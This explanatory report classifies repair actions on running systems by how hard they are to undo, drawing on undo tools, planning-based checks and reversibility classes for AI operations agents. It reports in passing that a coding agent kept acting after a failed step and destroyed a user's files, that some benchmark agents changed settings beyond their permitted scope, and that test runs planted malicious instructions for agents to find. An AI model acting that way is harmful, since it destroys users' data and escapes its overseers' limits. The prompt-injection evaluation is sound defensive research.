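# Classifying infrastructure repair actions by reversibility and the cost of undoing them

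## What does it mean to undo a repair to a running system?

Companies that run websites, payment systems and other online services keep people on call to deal with failures. When something breaks, they usually change the running system by restarting a program, switching off a new feature, sending visitors to a different data centre or restoring last week's software. Each of these is a remediation action, which is a change someone makes to a running system to end or limit a failure.

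*Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) draws on Google's experience of keeping large services running. It advises teams to minimise the time their users spend with a broken service and to leave the full explanation for afterwards. Because understanding a failure is hard to speed up, Mace wants responders to have a few broad remedies ready that they can use without it. Responders who follow this advice act on guesses, some of which are wrong, and they then have to undo what they did.

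Undoing an action means taking any later step meant to remove its effects. The undo cost is the time, labour, lost data, lost service and added risk that step involves. Some repairs take a few seconds of one person's attention to undo, others take days of work, and a few have effects that no amount of work can remove.

### A small online shop

Suppose a shop sells kitchenware online. Customers reach it through its DNS name, a readable address that the Domain Name System translates into a numeric one. At that numeric address, a load balancer distributes visitors among twelve web servers, the computers that build the pages. Eight of the servers are in an eastern data centre and four are in a western one.

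A cache is a fast temporary store. It holds copies of the pages and prices that customers request most, which greatly reduces the load on the database. The database holds the records the business depends on, which are orders, payments, stock and addresses. Its primary copy is in the east and records every new order. A replica in the west receives each change a moment later.

The shop has put its new discount calculator behind a feature flag, a setting that turns program behaviour on or off without a new release. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes the technique as a way to change what a system does without changing its code.

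Staff manage all this through the control plane, the part of the system used to change the rest. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, contrasts it with the data plane, which does the service's actual job, such as sending a customer a product page. To launch a thirteenth web server, the control plane has to find a physical machine with room, connect the new server to the network, prepare its disk and issue its credentials. AWS deliberately keeps its data planes simpler and expects them to fail less often as a result.

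### What each repair changes

On a busy Saturday, the checkout starts to fail for some customers. The responder could begin by restarting a program. This leaves the code, settings and database alone, but it erases whatever the program held in memory, including half-finished requests, so restarting the cache empties it.

Turning off the discount calculator's flag changes one stored setting, and the web servers then run the older code path. Orders that the calculator has already priced keep those prices.

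If the servers look overloaded, the responder can add capacity, such as four more web servers. This increases the number of machines, the bill, and the number of programs connected to the database at once. Mace warns that adding capacity is rarely as simple as enlarging one program.

A traffic drain takes servers off the load balancer's list, so visitors are sent elsewhere while the drained machines keep running. The risk depends on when it is done. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), an account of how Google uses AI in its operations, gives the drain as its example of an action that may be low-risk in normal conditions and high-risk during a regional peak. In the shop, draining the east on a quiet Tuesday night leaves the four western servers with a modest load, but at noon on Saturday those four would have to handle traffic normally shared by twelve.

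A release rollback puts an earlier version of the shop's software back on the web servers. It changes the code that runs from then on, but doesn't remove what the newer version wrote to the database.

Failover moves work from a failed or suspect component to a standby. For the shop's database, that means making the western replica the new primary. Under the procedure in Google Cloud's *Promote replicas for regional migration or disaster recovery*, staff promote the replica so that it accepts new data, then point every program that uses the database at it. They also need to replace any other replicas of the old primary. Copying between regions lags slightly, so a replica that was five seconds behind when the eastern region went down may be missing up to five seconds of orders.

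A schema migration changes the structure of the database. The responder might add a missing column that the latest release needs, which leaves existing values untouched. Dropping a column that seems unused destroys every value in it.

Other repairs delete something, such as a jammed message queue, a table of corrupt records, a server, or an old backup that fills the disk. Whether a deletion can be undone depends on what someone set up beforehand. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay on what happens after AI systems make mistakes, gives the example of deleting a production server that holds live customer data. If no snapshot (a saved copy of the server's state) or other backup exists, the loss may be permanent.

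These actions also differ in blast radius, meaning the users, services and data that an action can affect if it goes wrong. A failed restart of one web server affects roughly a twelfth of the shop's visitors. The flag change looks much smaller, but it affects every customer at checkout at once.

### Restoration, compensation and repairing forward

Restoration returns the affected state exactly to what it was before the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of AI agents' actions, sets three conditions for it. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

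The shop's flag meets all three if we consider only the setting, but not if we also consider the orders. Suppose the discount calculator charged 300 customers twice before the responder turned it off. Those customers have seen the charges and their banks have acted on them, so no setting in the shop's system can return things to how they were.

The shop can refund them. This is compensation, a further action that reaches an acceptable state without restoring the original one. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, says that compensation need not return data to its original state. In an example from the reference site Enterprise Integration Patterns, reversing a bank transfer corrects the account balance, but the statement then shows two transfers, one made in error and one to cancel it. The business decides what counts as acceptable. In Microsoft's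 example, a traveller may get back only part of the fare for a cancelled flight.

Compensation can also fail halfway. If the shop's refund script crashes after refunding 140 customers, someone will rerun it, and the second run must not refund those 140 again. Microsoft therefore advises designers to build each compensating step so that repeating it does no further harm.

The responder may instead repair forward, leaving the earlier action in place and correcting the fault with a new change. This is not strictly an undo, but it is attractive when the old state has problems of its own. Suppose the shop released new software on Thursday, Friday and Saturday. Thursday's version introduced a bug, and Friday's closed a security hole. Going back to Wednesday's version would remove the bug but reopen the hole. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this to happen more often as AI speeds up coding,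 because dozens of unrelated changes may separate the running version from the last good one. They recommend switching off the faulty piece with a flag or having AI write a targeted patch.

A patch is new code written under pressure, whereas the old version has run before. This favors rollback, though less than teams tend to assume. Mace remarks that far too many teams believe their rollbacks are safe and learn otherwise during an outage.

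### When going back erases good work

Restoration is usually the best of these outcomes for a flag, but it can be the most destructive choice for data that other people are using.

A responder takes a snapshot of a shop's database, then runs a script at 10:00 to correct some prices. At 10:40 a colleague notices that the script has cut 500 prices to a tenth of what they should be. Restoring the snapshot would bring back every price, but it would also remove the 212 orders that customers placed in those forty minutes, along with their changes of address and the matching updates to stock counts. The restored database would match the snapshot exactly, but the shop would have no record of selling the goods that 212 people had paid for.

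Waghmare and Sufi produced the same effect in small tests. In one set, an agent edited a text file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and they then tried several ways to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved copy with both later versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, but it also deleted the new row.

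A narrower undo avoids most of the damage. The shop could restore only the prices that still have the wrong value the script wrote. Waghmare and Sufi tried this kind of conditional reversal on single database rows. It restored the intended row, left later edits to other rows alone, and did nothing if someone had since changed the same row. A person has to settle those last cases, but no one's later edits are lost.

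Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail system that could be restored to an earlier state without losing the mail that had arrived since. The system recorded each user request as it came in. After a mistake, the operator rewound the whole system to an earlier snapshot, repaired the fault, and replayed the recorded requests. This saved the incoming mail, but a repaired spam filter might now remove a message that somebody had already read. The system could not undo the reading, so it compensated by putting a note in the mailbox to explain the change.

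### Reversibility is separate from severity

It is tempting to treat "hard to undo" as another way of saying "dangerous". The two come apart in both directions.

On December 5, 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries web traffic for many other firms, affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic it serves. The outage lasted about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* attributes it to a configuration change that the company made across its whole network while rolling out a fix for a security flaw, and that it later reverted to end the outage. The action was severe but quick to reverse, although reverting the configuration did not recover the sales that other firms lost during the outage.

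An action is irreversible when nobody can undo or acceptably compensate for its effects with the means at hand, even if those effects are very small. Suppose the shop's responder, while clearing a stuck mail queue, sends one customer's order confirmation to a stranger. The harm is slight, because the stranger learns only that the customer bought a whisk. But, as Vanlightly notes, an e-mail that the wrong person has read cannot become unread, and an apology from the shop doesn't change what the stranger knows.

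Waghmare and Sufi therefore rank actions by what recovery would take, using five reversibility classes from "no effect" to "irreversible", and leave judging harm to other checks.

### Who acts, and how sure they are

On-call engineers still make many of these changes by hand. Scripts handle others, such as restarting any server that stops responding. Companies have recently begun to use AI operations agents, which are language-model systems that investigate failures and can propose or carry out repairs. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's agent, AI Operator, receives an alert, pursues several lines of investigation in parallel, picks a remedy and then waits to see whether the alert clears. It acts alone in minor incidents, but a human must approve critical operations. It has run on thousands of incidents. The same paper describes one in which it got the cause wrong and failed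 to fix the problem.

Wrong diagnoses are common enough that plans should allow for them. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 90 simulated failures, and they diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% correctly, depending on the agent and model. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 repair tasks in live applications, one of them a real online-shop platform, and the best configuration succeeded 64.3% of the time. Some failed runs had changed settings outside the permitted scope, and in others the repair did not persist after a restart.

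An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still choose the wrong repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop's cart service that fails because it cannot look up the address of another service it depends on. An agent may correctly locate the fault in the cart service and restart it, but restarting does not fix the lookup. Fu and colleagues cite the study's overall finding that between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

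People make this sort of mistake too. Mace describes a responder who drains a group of servers because a new release has caused errors there, and half an hour later sees the same errors on the next group to get the release. The drain took little effort to reverse, so the mistake did little harm.

Some rough arithmetic with the kitchenware shop makes the point general. Say the responder puts the chance that the discount calculator is to blame at 30%, and the chance that the primary database is to blame at 60%. Turning the flag back on after a wrong guess takes one minute. Reversing a needless failover takes three hours. The expected undo cost is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the cost of going back, which gives 0.7 × 1 minute, or about 42 seconds, for the flag, and 0.4 × 180 minutes, or 72 minutes, for the failover. The responder should try the flag first, although it is the less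 likely culprit. (The sum leaves out the outage that continues during the first attempt. If the flag took an hour to show any effect, the answer could change.)

A mistaken picture of the system can also prevent whoever made the wrong guess from carrying out the undo. Vanlightly recounts how Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, tried to create a folder and failed, but carried on as if it had succeeded. It destroyed a user's files by moving them one after another into the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in that folder.

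## Can it be proved in advance that an action can be undone?

A wrong guess about a failure does less harm when the responder already knows that the repair can be undone. Engineers can establish this in advance by building a general undo into the system, or by describing each operation in a formal language and having a program search for a way to undo it.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson's e-mail system has a general undo of this kind. They left the mail server almost unchanged and added a proxy between it and the users, a program that records each request before passing it on. They also added a storage system beneath the server that takes regular snapshots of everything on disk, including the operating system, the mail program and the mail.

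Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly at two o'clock and notices at three. To rewind, the operator returns the whole disk to its state just before two. If the nearest snapshot dates from 1:50, the system restores it and replays the missing minutes. The storage system copies the old data back without interpreting it, so this works whether a bad setting, a software bug or a faulty upgrade did the damage. The operator then repairs the filter and may change anything else, even the mail server program. Finally, the proxy replays the hour's requests against the repaired server.

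Replay works because the proxy records each user's request, such as deleting a particular message, instead of the change the server made on disk. Reapplying the disk changes would bring back the faulty filter's results. Mail programs also refer to messages by numbers that change when other messages arrive or are deleted, so a replayed request to delete message 7 might delete the wrong one. Brown and Patterson gave every message a permanent identifier to prevent this.

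In a benchmark that simulates 10,000 customers of an internet provider at the busiest time of day, the undo system added 484 milliseconds to the median session for reading mail and 141 milliseconds to the median delivery. The recorded requests would take about three and a half weeks to fill a 120-gigabyte disk.

Undoing was slow by comparison. Rewinding took 9 minutes 50 seconds, mostly because of a workaround that let the operator reverse an undo. The storage system's own restore took 8 seconds but destroyed all later snapshots. Replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic. At those rates, undoing half an hour of peak-time mail takes about 33 minutes. Users can read their mail during that time but not change it.

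The system keeps a compact fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the output during replay to decide which users need a note explaining a change. Differences that nobody saw are usually intended effects of the repair, so the system leaves them alone. If a user had filed a message in a folder that no longer exists after the repair, the system creates a substitute inside a "Lost&Found" folder.

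Rejected mail needed different treatment because a sender who learned that a message had failed may have sent it again or telephoned instead, so delivering the original during replay could cause confusion. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final rejection, typically for four hours. The sender immediately received a notice that delivery had failed and that the server would keep trying. An operator who fixed the server before the delay ended could still deliver the message normally.

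The proxy recorded 13 kinds of request but not account creation, so an operator would have to redo such administrative work by hand after a rewind. Brown and Patterson did not test whether real operators recover better with the tool, leaving that for later work.

### Searching for a way back in the cloud

Brown and Patterson could rewind the service because they controlled the disks under it. A company that rents servers from AWS doesn't control the disks and can only use AWS's API (application programming interface), a fixed set of commands for creating, changing and deleting what it rents. If no command puts a resource back as it was, the customer can't restore it.

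In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (2013), Weber, Wada and colleagues proposed checking those commands before anyone uses them. They modelled 35 AWS operations on resources such as virtual servers, virtual disks and network addresses. The model lists each operation's effects and its preconditions, which must hold before it can run. For example, a virtual disk can be deleted only if it is available and has not failed beyond recovery. Afterwards, the disk has either been deleted or failed beyond recovery.

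The check uses AI planning, an older branch of AI that doesn't involve language models. A planner takes a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted operations, and searches for a sequence of those operations that leads from the start to the goal. For each state in which an operation can be run, the checker works out every state that could result. It then gives the planner each resulting state as the start and the corresponding earlier state as the goal. The operation passes only if the planner finds a sequence for every pair.

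*Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System* (Wada and Weber, 2016), a patent on the method, describes what happens when a check fails. The checker records each pair of states with no route between them and reports the underlying causes to the user. The software can then warn an administrator who is about to run the operation, block the operation, or replace it with a reversible equivalent.

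Many actions cannot be proved undoable under the full model. Deleting a resource cannot be undone. Creating one cannot be guaranteed undoable either, because a new resource sometimes hangs in its "initializing" state and does not respond to any further command. Even stopping a server is not fully reversible, because starting it again may give it a different network address.

Weber and colleagues dealt with this by narrowing the question to the properties that the administrator lists as needing to be restored. The checker drops the others from the model. Someone who wants to undo a change in the number of web servers, for example, probably doesn't care when AWS created each one. The researchers also removed unrecoverable failures from the model and replaced each deletion with a "pseudo-delete", a soft deletion that only marks the resource until the administrator commits the change. With these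 adjustments, the checker covered all 35 operations in 11.0 seconds by solving 1,330 planning problems.

The one operation that still failed was creating an autoscaling group, a set of servers whose number AWS adjusts automatically. Daum, Torralba and colleagues, including Weber, re-examined the checker in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016) and confirmed that nothing fully reverses this operation. They call it "rectifiable" because it is possible to return to a state in which everything that was true before is true again, though additional facts may also be true. An administrator would still want to check those additional facts to see whether they matter.

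The original checker also raised false alarms. It rejected the operation that starts a server unless a person first added a rule that a stopped server has no network address. Without the rule, the checker tested the case of a stopped server with an address, which never occurs, and found no way to return the server to that state.

The same planner also generates the undo. Data61 (2014), an Australian research organisation, released a downloadable version in which an administrator types "aws-checkpoint" before making changes, and later either "aws-commit" to keep them or "aws-rollback" to go back. To roll back, the planner works out the steps that lead from the current state to the checkpoint. Reversing the administrator's commands one at a time would not always work, because some have no direct opposite and others depend on the state of related resources. The plan also includes alternative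 steps in case one fails.

Weber and colleagues tried the approach on their own routine work, which included enlarging a disk and adding a replica to a database server. None of their practical cases needed more than 20 steps, and carrying out a ten-step undo took about 145 seconds. That is a fairly short time if the plan works, though the researchers chose the tasks themselves.

### A formal definition

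Planning researchers have made the idea of a way back precise. They describe a state *s* as the set of facts that are true in it. An action *a* has preconditions, a set del(*a*) of facts it makes false and a set add(*a*) of facts it makes true. If the preconditions hold, running the action gives the new state

*a*[*s*] = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

In words, take the old facts, remove those the action deletes and include those it adds.

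Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, built a general definition on this. Let *S* be the set of states one cares about. The action is *S*-reversible if, for every state *s* in *S* where it can run, some sequence π of available actions satisfies

π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

The sequence may differ from state to state. If one sequence works for every state in *S*, the action is *uniformly* *S*-reversible, and that sequence is its reverse plan. If *S* contains every conceivable state, the action is *universally* reversible.

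Eiter, Erdem and Faber worked on the uniform case in 2008. They proposed, according to Daum and colleagues, a library that pairs sequences of actions with sequences that always undo them, so that software could look up an undo sequence when it needed one. A fixed sequence is convenient for a responder in a hurry, but it fails when different states require different steps.

A virtual disk shows the difference. Suppose a provider lets customers attach a disk to a server at any time but detach it only while the server is stopped. (Real rules vary, but Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, noted that attaching to a running server is no problem while detaching might be.) A small model then needs four operations:

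| Operation | Precondition | Makes false | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach | disk free | disk free | disk attached |
| Detach | disk attached, server stopped | disk attached | disk free |
| Stop | server running | server running | server stopped |
| Start | server stopped | server stopped | server running |

If the server was stopped when someone attached the disk, the undo plan is "detach". If it was running, the plan is "stop, detach, start". Each plan restores the exact earlier state, so attaching is reversible. It is not uniformly reversible, because no single plan works in both cases. "Detach" can't run while the server is running, and "stop" can't run when the server is already stopped.

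If the model also includes the server's network address, and stopping and starting the server permanently changes that address, the plan for the running server no longer restores the original state. Attaching is then reversible only from states in which the server was stopped. The operation itself is the same, but the model now includes one more property that must be restored.

Attaching a disk isn't universally reversible even without the address, because universal reversibility covers every conceivable state, including impossible ones where a disk is both free and attached. Attaching the disk in that state makes "disk free" false, and no later operation can make both facts true again. Daum and colleagues avoid many such false alarms by having software work out rules that hold in every reachable state, for example that a disk is never both free and attached.

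Deleting the disk is harder to reverse. If the model records the disk's contents, deletion is reversible only from states in which a current snapshot exists. The administrator can then create a new disk from the snapshot, but without one, no sequence of actions can restore the data. Even with a snapshot, deletion is reversible only if the model leaves out the disk's identifier, because the new disk gets a different one.

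Morak and colleagues showed in 2020 that, with no limit on the length of the undo plan, checking reversibility is at least as hard as planning in general, and known planning methods can take exponentially long. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, extended the definition in 2026 to rules that apply to any number of objects, such as "any disk and any server". If *S* can be any set of states that first-order logic can describe, no algorithm answers correctly in every case. Fixing the collection of disks and servers makes the question decidable again. The AWS model is small enough to avoid these problems in practice.

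### What a proof covers

Weber and colleagues described a passed check as a formal guarantee that any sequence of the approved operations can be undone. Daum and colleagues found that the 2013 checker could miss a state from which no undo existed, because it saved time by varying only the facts that seemed relevant to undoing an operation and setting all the others to false. Their replacement fixes this and checks the same operations in about 15 seconds. It found no AWS operation that the earlier checker had wrongly approved, but the shortcut could still have led to wrong approvals for another provider's operations.

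Even a sound proof applies only to the facts in the model. The AWS model records whether a disk is attached, for example, but not what programs do with it, and Weber and colleagues left the internal state of resources for future work. Suppose a responder attaches a disk to the kitchenware shop's database server, and a faulty program then overwrites half the files on it. Detaching the disk returns the model to exactly its earlier state, but the files remain damaged. Brown and Patterson's rewind would have recovered them, because it restores everything on the disk, whether or not a model describes it.

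The proof also depends on which operations are available, because the definition requires π to consist of actions that someone can run. If the responder's account has permission to attach disks but not to detach them, a proof that relies on detaching a disk doesn't apply to that responder.

Capacity causes a similar problem. The plan "stop, detach, start" works only if the server starts again, but the provider may have no free machine of that size by then. Wada and Weber distinguish a strong plan, which reaches the goal however each step turns out, from a weak plan, which reaches it only if the steps go well. A plan can be classed as strong only because the modeller left out a failure that later occurs.

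Other people's changes are harder to rule out. Wada and Weber give the example of a server's public name, which its former owner cannot get back once another customer has taken it. Within one company, a colleague may start saving orders to the newly attached disk, and detaching it would then interrupt the shop. Planning the rollback from the current state helps with some of these changes, but the goal is still to restore the old checkpoint, so the plan may undo the colleague's work along with the mistake. STRATUS, an AI operations agent that can undo its own failed repairs, limits the problem by letting only one of its component agents make changes at a time, but people outside the system can still make changes.

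Weber and colleagues also offered an online check, which tests an operation against the system's actual state just before someone runs it. This avoids rejecting an operation because of situations that aren't present, but it adds a delay while the software reads that state. The check also can't account for later changes. If it approves attaching a disk at 10:00 and an administrator withdraws the permission to detach disks at 10:05, a responder who needs to undo the attachment at 10:10 will have a valid plan but won't have permission to carry it out.

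## How are repair actions sorted by how hard they are to undo?

Modelling every repair formally takes a lot of work, and even the AWS model covered only 35 operations. Companies can use rougher methods instead. They can order repairs and try the easiest first, or label each action by how much care a person or an AI agent should take with it.

### Trying the cheapest repair first

*Autopilot* (Isard, 2007) describes the software that managed the computers behind Microsoft's search engine. When a monitoring program reported an error, Autopilot chose one of four responses: do nothing, reboot the computer, "reimage" it (reformat its disks and reinstall the operating system), or mark it for replacement. The choice depended on the error and the computer's recent history. A computer that had run well for weeks and then had a single application fault might get no repair, in case the fault was temporary.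 Repeated errors within a short time led to rebooting, then reimaging, then replacement, while a fatal disk error led straight to replacement.

Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues used a similar ladder inside a single program in *Microreboot* (2004). They built an auction site modelled on eBay, with recovery software that first restarted only the components that seemed faulty, usually in about half a second. If errors continued, it restarted the part that builds web pages, then the whole application, then the process running it (about 19 seconds) and then the operating system. If none of that helped, it called a person.

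Restarting components caused 78 failed requests on average, against 3,917 for restarting the process, so false alarms do little harm. If the monitor raises 49 false alarms, each followed by a needless component restart, and then detects one real failure, the fifty restarts lose about 3,900 requests, slightly fewer than one process restart. A monitor whose alarms are wrong 98% of the time would still be good enough, provided it detects real failures promptly.

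*Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies* (Shani and Meek, 2009) notes that experts often hand-write the policies that set the order of repairs, without systematically optimising them for costs such as downtime. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) reports that an adaptive system cut interruptions to virtual machines by 26% compared with the previous fixed strategy. Facebook (2020) uses past fixes to predict which repair is likely to work, and weighs the costs and benefits of each. In some cases it prefers to try a reboot or firmware upgrade before anyone touches the hardware, because these take less time.

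These ladders rank repairs by how hard they are to try, which usually matches how hard they are to undo. But deleting a jammed message queue takes a second and may be permanent, while moving a data centre's traffic takes longer and may be easy to reverse. Isard encountered this difference when applications other than search began to use Autopilot. Reimaging suited the search engine because it kept redundant copies of its index, but applications that store data sometimes needed a chance to copy any surviving data from the disks before Autopilot reformatted them.

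Ganeti's *Instance auto-repair* (2012), a design for software that manages clusters of virtual machines, ranks repairs by perceived risk instead. The lowest level repairs a machine's storage without touching the machine itself. The higher levels are, in order, moving the running machine to another host, restarting it on a standby host (which loses whatever it had in memory) and reinstalling it (which loses data). An administrator who permits one level also permits all lower levels.

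Even this ranking describes only the typical case. Repairing storage can mean replacing a failed copy of a disk. Ganeti acknowledges that this risks losing data if the copy in use turns out to be damaged and the discarded one was recoverable.

### The five reversibility classes

A ladder works for a handful of repairs that someone has thought about beforehand. An AI agent may have hundreds of tools that were never arranged in order. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify each action separately and suggest a rule for each of their five classes:

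| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
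| R4, irreversible | No way to recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

An action is R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to write it back and no outside observers. An audit log may provide only the record. Suppose the kitchenware shop's log shows that the discount calculator's flag was on until 10:04, but the agent's account doesn't have permission to change it back. A person has to do it, so the action is R3 for that agent. If the agent does have permission but customers have already paid the wrong price, the action is R2, provided a refund is acceptable.

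An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified action counts as R4. A company can lower an action's class by saving the earlier state first, but the software must confirm that the copy exists before it acts. When Waghmare and Sufi made the copy unavailable in their file tests, the action reverted to R4 and the edit did not go ahead. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of an action that discloses information to outsiders.

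The class also assumes that the action works as intended. The scheme doesn't cover a restart that leaves a server hanging, although the AWS planners spent much of their effort on such failures.

R3 is the least tidy class because it includes both actions that need someone else's help and every change to access rights, passwords or availability, however easy the change is to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi list this mixture as a limitation. It is especially awkward for repairs, because an agent that applied the definition literally would have to ask permission to restart one of the shop's twelve web servers.

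### How other schemes divide actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. It traces them to sagas, a 1987 database technique that pairs the steps of a long transaction with compensating steps. An *idempotent* action, such as reading a file, changes nothing outside the agent. A *reversible* action has an exact inverse that puts everything back as it was. A *compensable* action has no exact inverse and can only be compensated for. An *irreversible* action has no inverse, and compensating for it is either impossible or prohibitively expensive.

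The first name, "idempotent", is slightly misleading because an idempotent action can still change the system. Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the formula that Zhai and colleagues give matches this definition. Setting a flag to "off", for example, satisfies the formula but changes the system.

The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If seven of the shop agent's ten tools qualify, the ratio is 0.7. The paper infers that at least 30% of the agent's actions can be expected to carry an unavoidable cost if someone later needs to change course. This doesn't follow without an assumption about how often the agent uses each tool, since it might read logs a hundred times and never use the tool that deletes servers.

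Their experiment is more persuasive. A simulated user changed the instructions halfway through a task, after the agent had already done something that conflicted with the new ones. One method went back only as far as the first conflicting action that had no exact inverse. Another undid everything and started again. Over 144 runs each, quality was about the same (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5), but the first method discarded 0.78 completed steps per run and the second discarded 11.41. The tools were simulated and already labelled with their classes, so the experiment shows that correct labels are useful but not that anyone can assign them correctly.

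Three classes may be enough for someone watching an agent work. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows users whether each action is reversible, compensatable or irreversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses twelve classes that combine reversibility with the seriousness of the consequences. It counts deploying software to production as irreversible, but Autopilot kept recent versions on each computer so it could return to them quickly.

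Similar labels can also mean different things. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) uses four levels, R0 to R3, and rates sending an e-mail to someone outside the company as R2, while Waghmare and Sufi rate it as R4. A company that used the labels from the first scheme with the approval rules from the second would let its agent send such e-mails from a pre-approved budget.

### Testing the classes on real tools

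Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, classifying 333 tools as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. By these draft labels, more than half of the 203 tools that can change something are irreversible, and only 31 are exactly restorable.

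Developers of MCP tools can already attach hints about whether a tool only reads, whether it destroys anything, whether repeating it is safe and whether it reaches the outside world. A tool with no hints is assumed to be destructive and to reach the outside world. Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard's blog, adds that software should rely on the hints only if they come from a trusted server.

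Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the result with their own labels. The two differed for 118 tools, with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. This is partly because no combination of hints in their translation means "compensable". For 61 tools, the difference would change whether an agent has to ask for approval. An agent following the hints would ask for 41 tools where the labels don't require it, and would not ask for 20 where they do. Ten of those 20 tools are read-only according to the hints but irreversible according to the labels.

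It isn't clear which side is right, because the labels are drafts. Sufi, one of the study's two authors, did the only human check, reviewing 150 tools and leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi rated the first nine tools individually, then approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for the other 139. The researchers don't treat the result as independent agreement or as a measure of accuracy.

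The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the 51% match understates agreement across the whole collection. If each class's match rate held for all its tools, the overall match would be about 74%, mostly because read-only tools are easy to recognise. Sufi upheld 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels, but only one of 31 R1 labels. The R1 disagreements matter most because R1 is the class in which an agent may change something without asking first.

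Direct tests of undoing help explain why repair actions are difficult to sort. Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools for Git, which keeps the history of a set of files, and SQLite, a small database, through 16 scenarios with two sample texts each. Saving a change in Git is R1 in their list, and the documented undo exactly reversed an ordinary save. When the save completed a merge of two versions, the undo brought back the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had saved something after the agent, going back one step removed the colleague's save from the current history and left the agent's in place.

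In SQLite, creating a table and then deleting it usually left no trace. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, the database kept a small internal table after the deletion, which supports the label R2. The tool that writes data is R4 because it commits each change immediately, leaving nothing for a later "rollback" command to cancel. The researchers could still use their conditional reversal on its changes because they had saved the old values, so the R4 label fits the tool better when there is no backup.

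Finally, they replayed 2,158 recordings of an AI agent working on tasks in areas such as banking, travel, office work and customer service to see where different rules would have stopped the agent to ask a human. In 949 of the recordings, someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A simple rule of asking before every write would have stopped 18 of those actions, and the class-based rule would have stopped all 29.

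The extra 11 came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read private data. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the class-based rule also stopped 18. The classes didn't reduce approval requests either. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the class-based rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. This is unsurprising because the tested rule asks about everything from R2 upwards and had no pre-approved budget for R2. The recordings came from one model, and the tasks were not repairs to failing services, so the results could differ for an operations agent.

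### Classifying the shop's repairs

The same approach gives provisional labels for the kitchenware shop. These labels are based on the recovery each action needs, without the rule that puts every change in availability into R3.

| Action | Usual class | What undoing requires | What raises the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order logs | R0 | Nothing | The agent sends customers' details outside the company (R4) |
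| Turn off the discount calculator's flag | R1 | The old setting and permission to write it | Customers miss a promised discount and need refunds (R2) |
| Drain the eastern data centre | R1 | Putting its eight servers back on the load balancer's list | The four western servers overload and staff have to revive them (R3) |
| Roll back the web servers' software | R1 | A stored copy of the newer version | The older version damages data that the newer one wrote (R3) |
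| Add a column to the orders table | R1 | Dropping the column | New orders store values in it that staff must move first (R3) |
| Restart one web server | R2 | Customers repeating the requests that failed | The server's memory held the only copy of their baskets (R4) |
| Restart the cache | R2 | Time for it to refill from the database | The database can't carry the extra load meanwhile (R3) |
| Add four web servers | R2 | Removing them and paying for the hours used | Their connections overwhelm the database (R3) |
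| Fail over to the western database | R3 | Rebuilding the eastern copy and switching back | Some orders never reached the west and nobody can recover them (R4) |
| Drop a column | R3 | A backup, and staff to fit the old values into a table that has since changed | No backup contains the column (R4) |
| Delete a jammed message queue | R4 | Impossible without a copy of the messages | Already the highest class |

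### Why the command's name is not enough

Actions in every row except the last can move into a class that is harder to undo, often even when the responder types the same command. A list that always assigns restarts to R2 will therefore sometimes be wrong.

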